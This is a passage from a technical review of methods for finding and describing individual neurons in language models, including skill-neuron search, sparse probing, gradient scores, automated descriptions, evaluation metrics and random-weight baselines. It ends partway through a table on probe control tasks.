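Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on these neurons. They added random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the neurons' activations, either starting with the highest-scoring neurons or in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much more when they started with the skill neurons. The same neurons mattered when they adapted the model to the task by two other methods that leave the neurons' weights unchanged. They also kept only the top 2% of neurons active in the upper nine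 layers and fixed the rest in those layers at their average activations. With prompts trained for this reduced model, accuracy was still 89.3% on SST-2 and 70.0% on MNLI.

The neurons found for one task also mattered for related tasks. Adding noise to the neurons ranked highest for SST-2 or IMDB lowered accuracy on Tweet more than adding noise to those ranked highest for inference or topic tasks. The rankings were also more similar for tasks of the same type. So the search finds something more general than the quirks of one dataset, which is some progress towards the third requirement for a building block.

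It is harder to say whether the search finds more than words. Wang and colleagues listed the words whose vectors were most and least similar to the weights of the top SST-2 neuron, and concluded that these words do not express sentiment. But the least similar words include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all of which a critic might use about a bad film. Wang and colleagues have a better argument that the neurons don't merely select a label word. When they replaced the label words with random ones, the neuron rankings remained similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

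### Correlating neurons with other measures

The threshold rule needs a label for each example, but researchers may want to search for a skill that nobody has labelled. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the label with any number they could compute for each example. They trained a soft prompt of 20 tokens for Qwen 1.5, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and placed it after the question because each token in a next-token model can only use information from earlier tokens. They then correlated each neuron's activation at each prompt token with the chosen number, and kept the neurons with the strongest correlations. When the number is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, this method is close to that of Wang and colleagues.

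In two of the experiments, the number was such a label. In one, it separated questions about spatial relations from questions that called for a metaphor. The other used HANS, a set of sentence pairs made to expose models that rely on simple shortcuts, such as word overlap, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The label marked the pairs that invite the word-overlap shortcut, and the ten best neurons had correlations of at least 0.43 with it.

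If the correlation of 0.43 were exact, the label would account for about 18% of the variation in the neuron's activation. How much of the correlation could be due to chance depends on the number of examples. The best of 100,000 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of about 0.42 with 100 examples, but only about 0.14 with 1,000. Taking the best of 20 prompt tokens raises both figures somewhat.

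The third experiment used the model's loss on each question instead of skill labels. The questions were multiple-choice arithmetic from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked at the ten questions on which the selected neuron had its lowest activations. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to pick the answer. For example, 56510 × 52373 must end in 0, so 2959598230 can be picked without further calculation. The neuron's activations on all questions with this property were clearly different from those on the others.

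The search was useful because it led the researchers to a pattern they had not known to look for. But it does not show that the model takes the shortcut. A neuron could track how easy a question is, and these questions may be easier for some other reason. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and leave the causal tests to later work. One such test would be to change the wrong choices so that they all end in the same digit as the right one, and check whether accuracy drops.

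### Sparse probing

Methods that score neurons singly can miss a property that is spread over several of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses sparse probing, which trains a probe that may draw on at most $k$ neurons. The procedure for one property and one layer is:

1. Collect examples with and without the property, including near misses.
2. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
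3. Train a linear probe on these neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain, and continue from 256 neurons down to one. For small $k$, an exact search can instead find the best set.
4. Test each probe on new examples and compare the results for different values of $k$.

The test measures the probe's precision $P$, the share of flagged examples that have the property, and its recall $R$, the share of examples with the property that it flags. It combines them in the score $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. If this score hardly drops when the probe uses one neuron instead of 256, the property is concentrated in a single neuron. The study ran this test for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The method needs no trained prompt, and the same labelled text works for any model.

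The neurons a probe picks depend heavily on how closely its negative examples resemble the target. A probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may pick a neuron that responds to people in general. To find neurons for "social security" and 20 other compound words, the study therefore compared each one with phrases containing only one of its two words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they turned out to be polysemantic. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", which were absent from the training examples.

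The same thing can happen with a property that seems easier to isolate. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but less than half of its activations were on such titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to lower the score.

A probe that needs several neurons also doesn't prove that the model stores the property in superposition. If a set of neurons detects athletes better than any single neuron does, each neuron may respond to a mix of things, so that only their sum identifies an athlete, or each may detect a different sport. The study found some sport-specific neurons, though most of them responded to anything about their sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A property such as "living female soccer player" could also combine three properties that each have their own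 neuron. Checking which neurons are active together can identify separate neurons for each sport, but it can't distinguish superposition from a combination of properties like this one.

Larger models concentrated properties in fewer neurons on average. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size, but parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. One possible reason is that a large model can divide a property into finer ones. It might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code, and shouting on the internet, instead of one neuron for all words in capitals.

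Model size also affected how much a single neuron mattered. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, with little effect on other text in both. A probe can therefore find an equally clear French neuron in both models even though the larger model depends on it much less.

### Why a ranking can mislead

A common way to rank neurons is to train a probe on all of them and sort them by the size of the probe's weights, largest first. Researchers then test the ranking by having the same probe predict from only the top few neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this test mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a strong probe can reach high accuracy even with poorly chosen neurons. Well-chosen neurons can also look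 useless if the probe is weak.

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and both predict whether a noun is plural. A probe that penalises extra weights may use one and give the other a weight of zero. The ranking then puts one first and the other near the bottom, although the model may rely on either or both. Testing each ranking with several kinds of probe helps to separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. For small $k$, the exact search in sparse probing removes one source of error by finding the best set of neurons for the probe. But it would still pick only one of the two identical neurons, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* acknowledges that sparse probes can overlook redundant neurons.

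Antverg and Belinkov's other criticism applies even to a perfect ranking. They found that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, had similarly found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. In artificial tasks, probes could read a property well above chance even when it was distributed in the data as random noise and so could not help.

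### Scores from gradients

Gradient methods try to rank neurons by their effect. Zeroing each neuron in turn for every example would be expensive, but a straight-line approximation of the loss $L$ around the actual activation $h$ gives

$$L(0) \approx L(h) - h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \left|h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right|$$

estimates how much the loss would change. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons at once. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, used this score to find what they call task-specific neurons. Researchers also use attribution scores of this kind when they trace circuits.

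The approximation assumes that neurons act independently and that the loss changes linearly. Leng and Xiong argue that the curvature can be ignored because the second derivatives of the activation function tend to be zero, but the loss also curves because the model turns logits into probabilities. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens, and the correct one has a logit equal to the neuron's activation $h$ while the other has a logit of 0, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-h})$. For $h = 4$, the loss is about 0.02. Zeroing the neuron raises it to 0.69, an increase of 0.675, but the score $R$ is only 0.072. The method can therefore greatly underrate a neuron that makes the model confident in the correct answer.

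Leng and Xiong trained Llama-2 7B on 12 tasks, six that require choosing a label and six that require writing text, then selected the top 10% of neurons for each task. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered average accuracy on the labelling tasks from 87.7% to 76.0%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 84.8%. The score on the writing tasks, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 for random neurons. BLOOM, a multilingual model of about the same size, gave similar results.

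In a second experiment, they trained only the selected neurons of the original Llama-2. This raised average accuracy on the labelling tasks from 53.3% to 83.2%, while training a random 10% raised it only to 54.8%. The difference is partly due to how the score works. Because a neuron adds $h\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, $h\,\partial L/\partial h$ equals $w_{\text{out}} \cdot \partial L/\partial w_{\text{out}}$. A high score therefore means that the loss is sensitive to changes in the size of the neuron's output weights. This makes the neuron promising to train, but doesn't show that it was involved in the task before training.

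A rule that selects the top 10% of neurons will return 10% for any task, even a meaningless one. Some of those neurons may matter for everything the model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a very small set of "keystone neurons" that are highly active across many kinds of task, and removing them makes the model's behaviour collapse. If such neurons rank highly for a task, removing them will do far more damage than removing random neurons, even though they are not specific to that task. Experiments therefore need to measure the damage to other tasks as a control. Leng and Xiong did this within each group of six tasks, and zeroing a task's neurons harmed that task more than the other five.

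They also argue that training on one task helps with another when the two share many neurons. For two groups of three tasks, they report an overlap of 20.8%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group. If each task's set were a random 10% of the neurons, the overlap would already be about 16%. An experiment in which they controlled the overlap directly gives better evidence. Training 10% of the neurons, with a 70% overlap with those for the test tasks, gave 82.0% accuracy, while training 30% with only 10% overlap gave 81.4%.

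### How directly neurons affect the answer

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, directly measured the effects that gradient scores estimate. They gave seven models questions such as which city is the capital of Japan, changed the activation of one randomly chosen neuron in small steps, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the change in activation and the probability was at least 0.95 for changes of up to 2 in either direction. Between 92% and 97% of neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% were in Qwen2.5 7B. Increasing a neuron's activation raised the probability of the correct answer for about half of the neurons and lowered it for the rest.

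Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga call the slope of this line the neuron's empirical gradient. Since measuring it takes many runs, they estimate it with NeurGrad, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. On Llama-2 7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured slopes and took 0.16 seconds. Integrated gradients, an established method that adds up gradients over many small steps, had a correlation of 0.54 and took 19 seconds. They explain the linearity by saying that any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, but then the slope should equal the ordinary gradient, so it is unclear why the sign correction is needed.

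They then used the estimated slopes to find skill neurons on a benchmark of 22 multiple-choice tasks. They computed every neuron's slope for each answer option, then kept the neurons whose slope was most consistently the highest or lowest for the correct option. On Llama-2 7B, a vote among these neurons was better than one based on activations for commonsense questions (63.9% against 61.3%) but much worse for news topics (70.2% against 84.9%).

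The most important result for anyone searching for building blocks is that the ranking mattered little. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga divided the ranked list of 352,256 neurons into groups of 64 and made predictions from each group separately. Accuracy declined only gradually down the list, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing. When almost any 64 neurons carry some information about a task, a link to the task is not enough to identify the neurons that solve it.

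The slopes may also depend on the answer's wording. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for "yes" and "no". This would happen even if the neurons had no particular role in comparing sentences, because when two answers share nearly all the probability, raising one lowers the other. The selected neurons worked almost as well after changes to the instructions or the worked examples in the prompt, but much less well when different tokens stood for the answers. The rankings from Wang and colleagues' activation method had stayed largely the same after such a change. So at least some of the neurons that the gradient method finds probably serve to produce a particular answer word.

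## Describing a neuron and scoring the description

After a search produces a list of task neurons, researchers have to work out what each one does. The three main methods are to read the texts that activate the neuron most, to have a language model write a description from such texts, and to work out which words the neuron's output weights promote. The first two show which inputs activate the neuron, and the third shows how it affects the model's prediction.

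In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat explaining what activates a neuron and explaining how it affects the model's output as separate problems. They suggest that an ideal account of a neuron would cover both, perhaps with a different description for each. The "weather" neuron in OPT, for instance, detects one word and promotes others.

Researchers can get a list of the words a neuron promotes from the weights alone. But the list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits, not what later layers do with its output. It is also misleading for entropy neurons, and a gated neuron suppresses the listed words when its activation is negative. Researchers can test an input description by checking when the neuron fires, but to test an effect description they have to change the activation and look at the output.

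### Strongest examples and the BERT illusion

To describe a neuron from its strongest examples, a researcher runs the model over a corpus, sorts the texts by the neuron's activation, and looks for what the top ones have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the resulting description can depend on the corpus. They ran BERT, a masked model, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora. For each sentence, they took the final layer's 768 outputs at a special token marking the start of the input and treated each output as a neuron.

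On Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active when people asked about the meaning of a song. On Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, it was most active on sentences in which a character takes something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A description based on only one corpus would have been clear but would have failed on the others.

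The study then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction, or a random selection, and the annotators did not know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the random selections. So most of the patterns were real, but they were not evidence that the neuron had a special role.

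Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a cluster of related sentences. That cluster changes with the corpus because each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. The annotators also added some error, since the most generous found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

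Some directions kept part of their meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four corpora, when chance would produce almost none. However, the tokens that most often showed this pattern were ones like the quotation mark, "can" and "is".

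The finding that neurons did no better than random directions may not apply to MLP neurons. The 768 neurons in that comparison are entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to do better. MLP neurons might do better, but researchers have to measure this. They also have to check a description on several corpora and on weaker activations.

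*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to a particular next token may avoid the illusion, because they predict the same token in any context and so are more likely to behave consistently. The strongest examples for each neuron studied came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of mixed text. But the paper leaves weaker activations to later work, and it says the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

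### Descriptions written and tested by language models

Reading examples by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work for GPT-2 XL, a model with 307,200 neurons. As Feldhus and Kopf describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Give GPT-4 some texts that strongly activate a neuron, and have it write a description.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, only the description and a text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
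3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Most of the scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700. Either figure is less than 0.6% of the neurons. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 missed it, or that the simulator used the description poorly. Language models also tend to write descriptions that are too broad.

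Choi and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Transluce, improved the method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. Heap, Lawson and colleagues explain in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that Choi's team generated several descriptions for each neuron from different subsets of its strongest examples and chose among them by score. The team used the top-scoring descriptions to train smaller models that describe and simulate neurons with less compute.

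When we choose the highest-scoring of several descriptions, its score is partly due to luck, just as when we choose the best of many neurons. If ten equally good descriptions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.08 too high on average. The reported score should therefore again come from new texts.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so other researchers give a model simpler tasks. In detection, the model predicts which texts contain tokens that activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the neuron.

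*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a test of the first kind. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used each description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 56.5% of the time for an ordinary small transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 86.6% for a transformer that has many more neurons per layer and keeps only the most active ones at each step. It was 66.7% for an ordinary transformer with equally wide layers, so width explains only part of the difference. Because GPT-4o-mini did well on the sparse transformer, its poor results on ordinary ones are probably due more to their neurons than to its ability to describe neurons.

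### Measuring how well a description fits

All of these scores compare when the neuron fires with when the description applies. NeuronEval, the framework that Oikarinen and colleagues propose, makes the comparison explicit. The activation vector $a$ lists the neuron's activation on each of $n$ inputs, which may be single tokens or whole texts. The concept vector $c$ lists, for the same inputs, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the description applies. These numbers can come from existing labels, human raters or a language model. A metric then turns the two vectors into one score. In the method of Bills and colleagues, $c$ contains the simulator's predictions and the metric is the correlation

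$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each vector.

Other metrics need yes-or-no values, so researchers set a threshold, for example by counting the highest 5% of activations as firing. If $A$ is the set of inputs on which the neuron fires and $C$ the set to which the description applies, the intersection over union and the $F_1$ score are

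$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}.$$

Since $F_1$ always rises with IoU, the two rank descriptions in the same order.

Suppose a neuron fires on 40 tokens in a text of 100,000. The description "capital cities" applies to 50 tokens, and the neuron fires on 36 of them. "City names" applies to 400 tokens, and the neuron fires on 38 of them. The IoU is $36/(40+50-36) \approx 0.67$ for "capital cities" and $38/(40+400-38) \approx 0.095$ for "city names". The last two columns of the table show the effects of removing half of the "capital cities" labels at random and of adding 50 more to random tokens.

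| Metric | Capital cities | City names | Capital cities, half the labels removed | Capital cities, 50 random labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing tokens that the description covers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Share of described tokens on which the neuron fires | 0.72 | 0.095 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.095 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| $F_1$ | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
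| Accuracy | 0.9998 | 0.9964 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

The broader description scores higher on the share of firing tokens it covers, even though the neuron fires on less than 10% of city names. A description that applied to every token would get a perfect score on this metric. Accuracy is also misleading, because the neuron fires on so few tokens that a description that applied to none would have an accuracy of 0.9996, higher than that of "city names".

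Researchers usually call the two shares in the table precision and recall, but they disagree about which is which. Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so recall is the share of firing tokens that the description covers, and precision is the share of described tokens on which the neuron fires. Other researchers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. Sparse probing follows this second convention. A precision of 0.9 for "capital cities" in one paper and a recall of 0.9 in another may therefore measure the same thing. IoU, $F_1$ and correlation are the same under either convention.

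Oikarinen and colleagues turned the changes in the last two columns into tests for metrics. They start with a description known to be right, or the best one available. In the missing-labels test, they remove about half of the positive labels at random, so the concept becomes too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random positive labels until there are about twice as many, so it becomes too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passes a test if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the neurons. In the example, accuracy drops by only 0.0001 and 0.0005, so it would fail both tests.

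They tried 18 metrics on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, $F_1$ and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes) clearly passed. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the averages first, so a neuron's average activity can distort it. Recall, the share of firing inputs that the description covers, never dropped in the extra-labels test. Precision, the share of described inputs that make the neuron fire, dropped in the missing-labels test for only 46% of real units.

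Most of the metrics that failed did so because concepts are rare. When the concept was present in more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly all the metrics detected the extra labels, but many no longer did as the concept became rarer. This matters for language, where a concept like "capital cities" may apply to one token in 2,000.

Correlation passed when the inputs were a uniform random sample, but failed when half of them were the neuron's strongest examples, as in the sample Bills and colleagues used. In the invented example, 25 random tokens have about a 9% chance of including a city name that doesn't activate the neuron, so the sample would usually contain no evidence against the description "city names". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also found that scores were much lower on random fragments alone than on a mixture of random and strongest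 ones. The learned features still did better than the baselines, so the mixed sample had exaggerated the scores but not changed which method did better.

The most common human test has the same weakness. Researchers show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits them, which measures only the share of the neuron's firing inputs that the description covers. They do this so that people don't have to label the inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire. Oikarinen and colleagues think this test contributed to the BERT illusion, along with the choice of corpus.

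Passing both tests does not prove that a metric is good, so the study also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions, most of them in the final layers of classifiers. It measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 means perfect separation. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while IoU and $F_1$ reached 0.81. Correlation on the mixed sample reached only 0.66. The ranking could differ for hidden neurons, whose functions researchers do not know in advance.

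A good match does not show that the neuron is the model's main detector of the concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that finding the best concept for a neuron and finding the best neuron for a concept are different problems. "Capital cities" may be the best description of the invented neuron even if another neuron in the model matches capital cities more closely.

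### Testing GPT-4's descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 produce 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for token sequences that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

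The neurons fired on 64% of the items that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the items on which the neurons fired. The average $F_1$ was 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an $F_1$ of 0, so the descriptions contained information about their neurons. But many were wrong about ordinary cases. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

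GPT-4's scores did not predict this. Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between the original score and $F_1$ was −0.1. A narrow range of scores can hide a correlation, but the scoring method was also weak. It used ten text samples for each neuron, five chosen for their strong activations and five at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the score will drop only if one of the five random samples contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

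Vague wording made the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of the descriptions for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". A description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" is hard to score because it is unclear whether pasta counts. Descriptions written as logical formulas are less ambiguous.

A description can also fit a neuron well even if the model doesn't use the neuron for that concept. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a single neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on sets of neurons with similar descriptions, using tasks about numbers, verb tenses, units and capital cities.

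The experiments compared three ways of choosing neurons: by GPT-4's scores for the relevant concept, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test inputs. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by GPT-4's scores changed the answer about as often as replacing random ones. For number expressions, it changed the answer more often than replacing random neurons, but far less often than replacing the neurons that followed the words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Replacing whole layers also changed the answers, so the tasks depended on information in the MLPs.

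This is strong evidence against using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that single neurons have no role in these tasks, because the test counts a swap as a success only if the model gives the other prompt's answer, and a neuron that contributes only a little would fail. The success of neurons that followed the words doesn't show that they represent concepts, because a detector for one particular number or city would do well for the same reason.

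### What a random network scores

An accurate description may still describe something the model did not learn. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Other copies kept the trained word embeddings or were the model as it was before training. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

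In the larger models, features of trained and random networks got similar scores, although the random networks predicted text very badly. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a token such as "weather" no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

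The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still turn each token into a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever "weather" appears. "The word weather" is then a true description, but the feature comes from the text and required no training of the network. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in later layers of trained models responded to more varied tokens, while those in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

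Despite this finding, trained models may contain something more abstract, which an average description score can miss. Heap and colleagues also scored the descriptions with AUROC, the chance that the judge rates an active example above an inactive one. A closely related metric failed the extra-labels test in NeuronEval, so a stricter metric might have separated the models better.

In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B without changing the models, but kept some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near random values. The feature descriptions scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Features can therefore have good descriptions even when the autoencoder has learned much less about which directions matter.

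One of these baselines, however, was only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues let training move its directions, provided each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit has a learned component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular concept, so a learned component of 0.6 can greatly increase its alignment with one. Good scores for this baseline may therefore be due in large part to learning.

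As a baseline, researchers should run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy should keep the mean and variance of each weight matrix, because Heap and colleagues found that such copies resembled the trained model more closely than the model before training did. The texts, the describer, the number of candidate descriptions and the metric should also stay the same. If descriptions of the trained model's neurons average 0.80 and those of the random copy average 0.74, training accounts for at most a small part of the score. Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features, so researchers need to measure this baseline for neurons too.

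Some descriptions can be poor even when the average score is good, so each neuron also needs an alternative description for comparison. The simplest alternative is a list of the few tokens on which the neuron fires most. If that list predicts new activations as well as "capital cities" does, the score is not evidence that the neuron responds to a concept.

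## Telling a concept from the word that carries it

A list of tokens is a simple formula saying that the neuron fires if the input contains any word on the list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for longer formulas that combine words and other labels with AND, OR and NOT. They found that many neurons in a text model followed quite crude rules about words. But a neuron that matches no such rule doesn't necessarily respond to a concept. To show that it does, researchers need prompts in which the concept appears without the word, or the word without the concept.

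### Formulas built from words

The text model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas examined the 1,024 neurons of its last hidden layer on 10,000 pairs of sentences. They labelled each pair with the parts of speech and common words in it (2,000 words in all), separately for premise and hypothesis. Four more labels recorded how many words the two sentences share. The search has four steps:

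1. Count the neuron as firing on a pair if its activation is above zero.
2. Compute the IoU between the pairs on which it fires and the pairs that have each label, and keep the ten best labels.
3. Combine each of the ten with further labels, using AND, OR and NOT, and keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU.
4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach a chosen length.

Suppose a neuron fires on 50 pairs. The hypothesis contains "sleeping" in 40 pairs, and the neuron fires on 30 of them, so the IoU is $30/(50+40-30) = 0.5$. The hypothesis contains "nobody" in 15 other pairs, and the neuron fires on 12 of them, so "sleeping OR nobody" has an IoU of $42/(50+55-42) \approx 0.67$. If the premise also contains "sleeping" in 8 of these 55 pairs, and the neuron doesn't fire on any of those 8, adding "AND NOT sleeping in the premise" raises the IoU to $42/(50+47-42) \approx 0.76$.

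This kind of search, called a beam search, is fast because it extends only the best formulas found so far, but it can miss the best one overall. In one test on an image model, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) found that 33% of the formulas from a beam search were not the best available.

Mu and Andreas found one neuron that fired mainly when the hypothesis contained "nobody", and another that fired on verbs such as "sitting", "eating" and "sleeping". "Nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the model's training data. A third neuron fired when the two sentences shared most of their words.

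They also measured the whole model's accuracy on the sentence pairs that made each neuron fire. The better a formula of up to three labels matched a neuron, the lower this accuracy was (r = −0.60). In a model that classifies photographs of scenes, the relation was positive (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten labels). The labels probably account for the difference. The image labels named things like water and houses, which help to identify a scene. The text labels described only words, parts of speech and overlap, which are too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

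The choice of labels also limits the conclusion about words, since a search limited to words can't return a concept. The formulas didn't fit very closely either. The "nobody" formula had an IoU of 0.465 and the word-overlap formula only 0.118, and scores were still rising at formula lengths above 30.

### Pasting in a word

Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to change the model's predictions. The model correctly judged that the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted a contradiction, although the premise leaves open whether anyone else is cooking. Adding "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women sitting around a table had the same effect.

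This is better evidence that the model relies on words than the formulas are. However, Mu and Andreas built the examples by hand and give no success rate for the text model. A new word also changes the activations of many neurons, so the test does not isolate the neuron used to choose it. The model learned its task from 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled. Its shortcuts may come from habits of the people who wrote and labelled the sentences, so the result doesn't show what self-supervised training produces.

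*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on large language models, using SAE features instead of neurons. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from other text. Other studies had interpreted features chosen this way as representing reasoning. Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature, for example three single tokens, into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

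For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No feature passed every test. The insertion results are stronger evidence than these counterexamples, because a thorough search will find some counterexample to almost any description. But the insertion results don't prove that a feature only detects words, because "therefore" is a sign of reasoning, and a feature that tracked reasoning might well respond to it.

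### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a similar problem. A probe that labels "dog" as a noun may have read the part of speech from the model's activations, or it may have recognised the word and learned during its own training that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise labels for words in this way. Their control task gives each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

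They tested this on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. The table gives results in percent for its first layer.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
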